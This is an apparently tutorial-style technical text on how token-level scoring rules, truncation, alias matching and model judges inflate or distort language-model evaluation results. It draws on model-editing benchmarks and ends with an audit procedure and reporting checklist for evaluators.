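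In free generation, an early mistake can also cause later tokens to be wrong. If every token after a mistake is wrong, the expected match rate in the three-token example falls from 0.90 to (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ÷ 3, or 0.813. This is still above 0.729, the probability of getting all three tokens right, because the match rate gives partial credit. In the Helen Keller example, a model that writes "Anne Frank" gets a match rate of 50% against "Anne Sullivan", although it names the wrong person.

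Teacher forcing raises the match rate because a token can count as a match even when it follows text the model would not have generated. Teacher forcing makes no difference if the evaluator requires every token to rank first.

### What cutting the output hides

A match rate compares two sequences of equal length, so the evaluator ignores everything after the reference answer's last position. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of outputs from edited models that look perfect when cut at that position but go wrong afterwards. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, with "April 1st" as the target, a model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In the other example, the question was who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the output repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

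The first output contradicts itself, while the second names the right person in a form no user would want. Whether the repetition should count as an error depends on whether the evaluator is testing if the model knows the fact or how well it would serve users. Truncating the output can also hide a correct answer. If a model writes "Her teacher was Anne Sullivan" and the evaluator keeps only the first two tokens, "Her teacher", the name is lost.

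### Model editing under two evaluations

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether editing methods that scored close to 100% in published tests could correct a model's real mistakes. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. In one item, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target is "Horacio Coppola". They edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model.

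The experiments covered six editing methods. FT-M retrains part of the network on the new answer, MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes, and ROME and MEMIT change weights in layers linked to the recall of facts. GRACE and WISE store the edits in added memory. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, although MEND could not run on Llama-3-8b. Each edit started from the original model, and each evaluation had four parts.

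| Part | Usual editing evaluation | Question-answering evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone, as in the edit | The question with a task instruction |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own output |
| End of the answer | Length of the reference | A stop marker, such as a full stop or line break |
| Grading | Match rate | Another model judges the answer right or wrong |

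In the first test, on Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods averaged 38.5% under the question-answering evaluation and about 96% under the usual one. Harder questions were not the main cause of the low score, since success also fell on two older editing benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact. Averaged over all three models, it fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

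The ranking of the methods also changed. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 99.8%, GRACE 98.3% and ROME 95.5% under the usual evaluation. Under the question-answering evaluation, ROME scored 58.5%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. A researcher choosing by match rate would therefore have preferred WISE and GRACE to ROME, even though they rarely produced an acceptable answer.

These figures are for one edit at a time. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, average success with generated answers was only about 9%.

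### Separating teacher forcing from truncation

The two evaluations differ in all four parts, so the fall from 96% to 38.5% is not purely a token effect. Yang and colleagues therefore ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged in a table where each row changes one more setting and keeps the earlier changes. The last column is the mean of the five methods.

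| Setting changed | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual evaluation) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| Teacher forcing removed | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Judge replaces match rate | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
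| Output runs to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

Of the 63 points lost on average, removing teacher forcing accounts for about 19 and no longer truncating answers at the reference length accounts for about 20. The instruction accounts for 17, mostly because GRACE's edits often fail when the prompt changes. The change of grader accounts for the other 7.

The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes. With the bare question as the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by only 4 points, because the edited models have learned to give the target after exactly that text and make few mistakes that teacher forcing would correct. Removing truncation as well lowers the score by another 61 points. The instruction helps the model to stop, so removing truncation has a smaller effect when the prompt includes it.

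The last step also depends on the judge, which Yang and colleagues instructed to reject repeated answers, so part of the drop comes from outputs that name the right person too many times. The figures are approximate. ROME scored 69.1% on Llama-3-8b in the main experiment and 55.6% in the controlled one with the same four settings, a difference too large to come from sampling 3,000 questions. Still, every method's score falls or stays level at every step, and the finding that both teacher forcing and truncation raise scores doesn't depend on the exact figures.

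### High match rates without the fact

With the instruction in the prompt, GRACE had a match rate of 41.2% under teacher forcing but only 3.6% when the model wrote its own text. An unedited model can do about as well under teacher forcing. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already matched 33.1% of the new answers' tokens on ZsRE before any editing. After all the edits, GRACE's match rate was 37.8%, while only 2.1% of the generated outputs contained the new answer.

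In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this credit to later tokens that are easy to predict. Once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", the model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was.

Liu and colleagues were studying edit locality, the requirement that an edit leave other facts unchanged. They had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct freely answer 2,000 ZsRE questions meant for testing locality. A judge model classified about 33% of the answers as agreeing with the reference. They then applied the two usual scores separately to the questions whose answers agreed and to the rest.

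| Judge's verdict on the free answer | Every token ranks first | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reference | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| Disagrees with the reference | 0.0% | 37.6% |

Neither score separates facts the model has learned from those it hasn't. The strict rule rejects nearly every answer, because the model uses different wording ("MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology") or starts with a full sentence. The match rate is nearly as high for facts the model hasn't learned as for those it has. An evaluator who reports match rates should at least give the unedited model's score on the same answers, so that readers can see how much the edit added.

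Liu and colleagues propose measuring locality by comparing the original and edited models' next-token probabilities after the question. This detects a change without a reference answer, but only at the answer's first token, so it might miss a change that affects only a person's surname.

### Longer targets

A benchmark of short answers can hide a failure to produce long ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports a severe case. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Park and Jo adapted the editing method MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with left-to-right models of similar size. They used 200 facts from KAMEL for each pair of models at each target length and scored the generated answers.

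| Tokens in the target | Llama 3 (left to right) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 (left to right) | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

Llama 3's decline is close to what a 97% chance of success on each token would produce. LLaDA's decline is much steeper. If it kept its 92% single-token success rate on each token of a longer answer, it would still get 72% of the four-token targets right.

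Many of LLaDA's failed outputs contained part of the target. At least one target token was in its correct position in 74.1% of failures for two-token targets, 63.0% for three-token targets and 59.9% for four-token targets. Across these lengths, fully correct outputs fell from 60% of all edits to 33% and then 27%, while outputs with at least one correct token fell from about 90% to 75% and then 71%. Outputs that were only partly correct therefore grew from about 30% of all edits to 42% and then 44%, because failures became more common.

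Park and Jo traced the problem to having optimised the edit only for a row of blanks, when the model has to finish a long answer with some of the blanks already filled. In one test, they took cases where LLaDA predicted every target token correctly from the blanks alone, then supplied the correct first token. In 33% to 53% of these cases, depending on length, at least one remaining prediction became wrong. Supplying correct tokens can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. When Park and Jo also fitted the edit to partly filled answers, LLaDA's success on four-token targets rose from 27% to 73%, and Dream's from 34% to 80%.

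CounterFact could not have revealed this failure clearly. Under LLaDA's tokenizer, about 98% of its 20,877 targets are single tokens.

### Free generation as a main score

Some editing researchers now treat generated answers as the main result. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use Yang and colleagues' protocol and put the teacher-forced scores in an appendix, saying they don't expect those scores to carry over to real use. Jung and colleagues call free generation a core metric and report it beside the teacher-forced score.

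In their results, match rate and free generation ranked two editing methods in opposite order. After a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the MQuAKE dataset, an existing method called AlphaEdit had a match rate of 98.6%, against 95.8% for their own method, GLIME. In free generation, GLIME gave the new answer on 77.2% of questions and AlphaEdit on 20.1%.

Generated answers can also score higher than teacher-forced ones. On paraphrased questions, GLIME scored 71.6% with teacher forcing and 81.2% without it. Jung and colleagues count a generated answer as right if the target appears anywhere in it, so an answer can open with "The country is" and still be right, though that opening would lower a match rate.

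Scores from free generation also depend on the prompt. Ikram and colleagues tested each edited version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without a question-answering context. On the WikiBigEdit dataset, their method scored 77.0% to AlphaEdit's 72.9% with the context, but 28.4% to AlphaEdit's 73.9% without it. A report should include the exact prompt and stopping rule with any generated score, just as it should include the target token with any token score.

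### Grading a generated name

After the model writes an answer, a human or a program has to decide whether it names the right person. The table shows the results of applying four automatic rules to possible answers about Helen Keller's teacher. The reference answer is "Anne Sullivan", and the alias list also contains "Annie Sullivan" and "Sullivan".

| Output | Exact match | Whole output is an alias | Output contains an alias | Word overlap (F1) | Right person? |
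|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Sullivan | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Annie Sullivan | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| Anne Sullivan Macy | No | No | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| Anne Frank | No | No | No | 0.50 | No |
| Ed Sullivan | No | No | Yes | 0.50 | No |
| Anne Frank, not Anne Sullivan | No | No | Yes | 0.57 | No |

Exact match gives no false credit here, but it misses two of the three right answers. On SQuAD, a reading test, Bulian and colleagues found that exact match gave an older system 71.6% and a stronger one 89.8%, while human raters gave them 83.3% and 96.8%. Comparing the whole output with a list of aliases accepts the wordings on the list but still rejects all others.

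Searching for an alias anywhere in the output works for full-sentence answers, but it also accepts denials, lists of guesses and people who share a surname. Short aliases are the riskiest, so an evaluator using this rule should probably remove "Sullivan" from the list. The rule also accepts broken text. Jung and colleagues show a model edited with WISE that answered a question about a man's nationality with "Canada" five times in a row, which would count as correct. The model gave the same output when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty. When they had GPT-4o grade GLIME's answers on MQuAKE, its score fell from 83.0% to 77.5%.

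Word overlap is a poor measure for names. The F1 scores in the table compare each output only with the main reference. "Annie Sullivan" and "Anne Frank" both score 0.50, although only the first is the right person. Adding "Annie Sullivan" as a second reference would raise its score to 1, but "Anne Frank" would still score 0.50. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. On answers that did not match a reference exactly, a cutoff of 0.5 matched the human verdict 76% of the time, and a cutoff tuned on other data matched it 83% of the time.

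A model judge can recognise a correct answer in new wording and reject one that denies it. BEM, a small model that Bulian and colleagues trained for this task, agreed with the raters on about 90% of the same answers. But Bulian and colleagues also found that BEM generally accepted extra details with no support in the source, such as a middle name, so a judge may pass an answer that is partly invented.

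The verdicts of larger judge models depend on their instructions. Yang and colleagues used a prompt that tells the judge to reject an answer that is incomplete, adds a wrong name or is repeated, while Jung and colleagues used one that tells it to check only whether the answer matches the target in meaning. A judge could therefore reject "Canada Canada Canada" under the first prompt and accept it under the second. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways, before editing and after editing with each of three methods.

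| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match, generated | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The judge gives AlphaEdit a higher score than exact match does, as expected if it accepts other wordings. But it scores RLEdit 14 points lower than exact match does, even though a judge should accept any answer identical to the reference. This is probably because the judge was given more text. Gu and colleagues note that most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while the outputs sent to judges may be as long as 512, and they warn that this mismatch biases the verdicts.

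They also question whether a right answer in generated text shows that the edit replaced the old fact. When given options that included the old and new answers, the model edited with RLEdit chose the new answer 41.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. Generated text shows what users would see after a given prompt, but it does not necessarily show that the model's knowledge has changed.

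### What grading costs

Ikram and colleagues say that earlier researchers used teacher forcing because it took less computation. For 10,000 questions, a match rate needs 10,000 forward passes. Generating the answers takes up to 160,000 with the limit of 16 new tokens that Jung and colleagues set, though stored results reduce the computation for each pass after the first in an answer. Comparing strings with an alias list adds almost no computation. A model judge adds 10,000 requests, often to a larger model or a paid service.

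For short names, an evaluator can avoid much of this work. A low limit on new tokens and a clear stopping rule keep outputs short, but the limit should leave room for the longest accepted answer and a few words after it. The program can accept any output that exactly matches a name on the alias list, apart from capitalization and punctuation, and send only the rest to a judge. The evaluator should tell the judge how to treat repetition, extra names and unsupported details.

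The evaluator should then grade a sample of answers by hand for each model under comparison, including some that the judge accepted and some that it rejected. The evaluator shouldn't expect the judge to match these grades perfectly, since two human ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time when Bulian and colleagues compared them.

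## Testing whether a conclusion depends on the scoring rule

Every scoring rule makes some mistakes, and evaluators can seldom remove them all after finishing a comparison. But they can check whether the mistakes are large and uneven enough to have produced the result. If model A beat model B, for example, they can score the same answers with a different rule and see whether A still wins.

### How scoring errors bias a comparison

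Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *m* the share of its right answers that the scoring rule rejects, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the rule credits. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − m)a + f(1 − a).

The first term counts the right answers that get credit, and the second counts the wrong answers that get credit. Epidemiologists have long used this formula for medical tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In this invented example, the scoring rule credits model A's wrong answers three times as often as model B's.

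| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, *a* | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Share of right answers rejected, *m* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of wrong answers credited, *f* | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Credit for right answers, (1 − m)a | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Credit for wrong answers, f(1 − a) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Model B is ten points more accurate than Model A but scores six points lower (0.42 against 0.48). A larger test wouldn't fix this mismatch, because it would only make the estimates of the two scores more precise.

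If both models have the same error rates, the order is safe in most cases. The formula can be rewritten as f + (1 − m − f)a, so

measured gap = (1 − m − f) × true gap.

With *m* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.30 for both models, A would score 0.48 and B 0.54. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but B stays ahead. The order holds whenever *m* + *f* is below 1. At exactly 1, every model gets the same score, and above 1 the order reverses, because the rule then credits wrong answers more often than right ones.

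The formula also shows when a single model's score is too high. According to Lee and colleagues, this happens when the true accuracy *a* is below *f*/(*m* + *f*), and the score is too low when *a* is above that threshold. In Ruscio and Thompson's data, first-token scoring credited 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 360 wrong answers and rejected 16 of its 140 right ones, so *f* was 0.05 and *m* was 0.114. (The false-credit rate of 12.7% given earlier divides the same 18 answers by the number of matches instead.) The threshold is therefore 0.30, close to the model's true accuracy of 0.28, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. On easier questions, with a true accuracy of 0.70, the same error rates would give a score of about 0.635.

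An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation, provided m + f is below 1:

a = (measured accuracy − f) ÷ (1 − m − f).

This recovers 0.30 and 0.40 in the example. In practice, *m* and *f* are estimated from a hand-graded sample, which adds uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, grading 100 right and 100 wrong answers from model A would leave a margin of about ±11 percentage points on its corrected accuracy, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

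### Why the error rates differ

Tokenizers are one cause. Short target tokens are easier for wrong answers to match, so *f* tends to be higher for a model whose tokenizer cuts answers into smaller pieces. Scores based on probability can have a similar bias. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models trained on the same content in ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes. When it ranked the models by average log-probability per token, those whose tokenizers cut the text into more pieces tended to rank higher (the rank correlation between average loss and token count was −0.93). The summed log-probability of sentences with the same meaning had no significant correlation with token count.

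The scoring rule can affect languages differently even when the evaluator grades generated text. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual question-answering benchmark, rescored 7,405 stored answers from each of three models after changing how word-overlap F1 splits text. The new version compared individual characters in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't normally put spaces between words. F1 rose by about 3 points overall, but by 22 to 26 points for Chinese and 24 to 29 for Japanese. Most of a model's apparent weakness in a language could therefore come from how the scoring program splits text.

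The value of *f* tends to be higher for question types where many answers share a first token, as university names do. It can also differ between two models on the same questions if one guesses the common first token more often.

The way a model words its replies can have an even larger effect. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined the scoring programs of eight benchmarks for models that process images and text. In one benchmark, MMAD, the model must say whether an industrial part is defective. If the reply contains no option letter, the program picks the option with the most similar spelling, so it counts "The object is a nail" as "Yes".

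For three of the five models tested, the spelling rule made no difference because they always replied with a letter. For Pixtral-12B, it gave an accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 44.4% when replies without a letter counted as wrong. For Llama-3.2-11B, the figures were 74.1% and 52.2%. Neither rule was reliable. In a sample of 110 replies without a clean letter, the models had chosen an option in 23%, but the spelling rule marked 72% correct. Counting all 110 as wrong rejected the 17% that gave the right answer in words.

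The direction of the error can also change. On a medical benchmark, a similar spelling rule lowered Llama's accuracy by 19 points, mainly because it overrode answers the program had already read correctly.

### Auditing a finished evaluation

The following procedure tests whether such errors affect a particular conclusion. It needs the models' stored answers and, for rules based on probability, access to their token probabilities.

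1. Write down the comparison that supports the conclusion, such as "model B is more accurate than model A on these questions", and decide how large a change would matter.
2. Draw a random sample of a few hundred questions and use the same questions for every model.
3. Score each answer with the original rule and several others, such as the first token of any alias, the full-answer log-probability, and generated text checked against an alias list. Grade as many of the generated answers as possible by hand.
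4. For each pair of rules, count the items that only the first rule marks right and the items that only the second marks right. Read a selection of both.
5. Split the results by the number of tokens in the reference answer, and by whether its first token also begins another answer.
6. Repeat the original comparison under each rule, with a confidence interval for the difference between the models.

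The sample has to be random because choosing difficult cases distorts the estimated error rates. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) checked an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported claims. For one prompt, 67% of the claims it flagged were actually unsupported in a sample weighted towards difficult replies, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. A separate sample of hard cases is still useful for learning how a rule fails.

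Step 4 uses separate counts because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Hasan and Lwowski found that some of MMAD's scoring programs read the first option letter in a reply and others read the last. For a model that reasons before answering, the two methods read different letters in 15.9% of replies, but the accuracy they measured differed by only 9.5 points (68.9% and 78.4%). The last letter matched the model's stated answer in every reply that gave one.

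Some disagreements between scoring rules may be numerical noise. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) scores whole numbers from 0 to 24 and multiplies a number's probability by the chance that no further digit follows, so that "1" gets no credit when the model is writing "12". The study counts how many screening decisions change when it applies this factor to every number. As a baseline, it also counts how many change when it reruns the original rule.

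The split in step 5 can reveal a reversal like the one between models A and B. Suppose that half the questions have answers with shared first tokens, and that each model's true accuracy is the same in both halves. Model A often starts its wrong answers with the shared token, so the rule credits 55% of its wrong answers in that half and 5% in the other. For model B, the rule credits 15% and 5%.

| | Model A | Model B |
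|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy, shared first tokens | 0.655 | 0.450 |
| Measured accuracy, distinct first tokens | 0.305 | 0.390 |
| Measured accuracy, all questions | 0.480 | 0.420 |

Model A leads only where a wrong answer can easily match. In a real evaluation, A might lead there because it knows more about universities, so the evaluator should grade full answers from the first half before deciding.

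### Repeating the comparison under each rule

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models with five versions of each prompt. One version asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the scoring program still looked for the option letter at the start of the reply. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, average accuracy was 14.2% with this prompt and 79.6% with the other four.

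They then tried two other ways of finding the answer in the same replies. The first searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second added "Final answer:" after the model's reasoning and made the model choose one of the four letters.

| Model | Mean of the other four prompts | First character | Phrase search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
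| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |

The two repairs recovered an average of 93.8% and 102.7% of the lost accuracy, so the apparent collapse came from the scoring rule. But the repairs rank the models differently. Qwen ranks last under phrase search and first under forced letter, because some of its replies repeated a letter over and over and the search picked up an early repetition.

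The scoring rule also affected results about confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with and without renormalising the option probabilities. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In one case, the error was 0.891 without renormalising and 0.066 with it.

A comparison between languages can depend just as heavily on the scoring rule. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, with tokenizers that compressed the two languages about equally. The models should therefore know roughly the same things. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter versions on ARC-Easy, a simpler science test.

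| Scoring rule | English model | Spanish model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 71.6% | 66.3% | +5.3 |
| Mean per character | 66.6% | 60.7% | +5.9 |
| Mean per token | 65.7% | 57.7% | +8.0 |
| Mutual information | 61.2% | 56.9% | +4.4 |
| Generated answer, exact match | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

All four rules based on probability favour the English model, but their agreement is weak evidence because each scores only the one wording that the benchmark supplies. Scoring generated answers by exact match rejects many right answers, which shrinks a real gap. But if it rejected half the right answers in both languages and credited no wrong ones, a true gap of 5.3 points would still appear as about 2.7.

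Janeiro and colleagues propose scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase, which reduced the gaps between their matched models to less than one point. The paraphrases have to cover every option, because paraphrasing only the right answers raised the 1-billion-parameter English model's accuracy by about 8 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12.

Some conclusions stay the same when answers are rescored. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that accuracy differed by 2 to 3 points between single-token and full-answer scoring, but the main effect barely changed. When the wrong options were popular ones, the paper's main measure, a correlation, went from −0.21 to −0.87 for Llama-3-8B under single-token scoring, and from −0.23 to −0.85 under full-answer scoring. Such a result is good evidence that the choice of target token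 didn't produce the finding.

The same check works for comparisons between prompts. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then compared how often different follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable replies, depending on the prompt. With only 48 replies per prompt, this variation was not statistically significant.

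A larger check used the same 300 pairs of models and questions under each prompt. With the original scorer, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher when the prompt expressed certainty than when it was neutral. With another model's ratings of the same replies, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other differences had the same direction under both scorers. The audit shows that the first result depends on the scorer, but it doesn't show which scorer is right, because the reference ratings also came from a language model.

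Crayton also tried correcting for the error rates. For one comparison, this gave a difference of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to support any conclusion. Grading the answers used in the comparison is therefore better than correcting the scores, if the evaluator has the resources.

### When two measures both depend on length

Some evaluations compare methods for predicting a model's errors. They need an uncertainty score for each answer and a correctness measure for labeling it right or wrong. AUC then measures how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones.

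Random mistakes in the correctness measure do limited harm, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Let *u* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *v* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

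measured AUC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1)(true AUC − 0.5).

With *u* and *v* both at 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards chance, but the better method still scores higher.

This protection fails if the correctness measure's mistakes and the uncertainty score both depend on answer length. A common uncertainty score is the probability of the whole answer with its sign reversed, which makes long answers look uncertain. A common correctness measure, ROUGE-L F1, compares an answer's wording with the reference and penalises extra words. A long answer that is right can therefore look both uncertain and wrong, and the evaluation then treats the uncertainty score as having predicted an error that the model didn't make.

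Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness measures, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the correctness measure changed the ranking of the methods. They also used answer length as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with the real methods when correctness was measured by word overlap or a similar automatic comparison, but ranked last when a model judged correctness.

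Four people each graded 450 of the answers. A prompted model judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.83 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). ROUGE-L F1 with a cutoff of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, agreed with them no better than chance (a kappa of 0). The models had been told to answer in complete sentences, so even correct answers contained many words that the short references did not.

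Santilli and colleagues recommend using model judges and checking them against human grades for each new task. They warn that using the same model in both the judge and the uncertainty method could make their errors correlated again. Adding answer length as a baseline is an easy test for this kind of bias, because a method that barely beats it may be measuring little besides length.

### What a paper should report

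Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the exact scoring rule and keeping the full generated text, so that others can rescore it. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting results under at least two rules, along with how often the program found no readable answer. For an evaluation that reads a target token, a reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose it. A paper should report:

- the tokenizer and the exact end of the prompt, including spaces and chat markers, with a few examples of target tokens;
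- the number of tokens in the reference answers, and which of them count towards the score;
- the aliases and foils, and any length correction or end marker;
- the option mass and the collapse rate for each model and type of question;
- the shares of right answers rejected and wrong answers credited, for each model or condition, with the number of answers graded by hand;
- the main comparison under at least one other rule, on the same questions, with the item-level disagreements.
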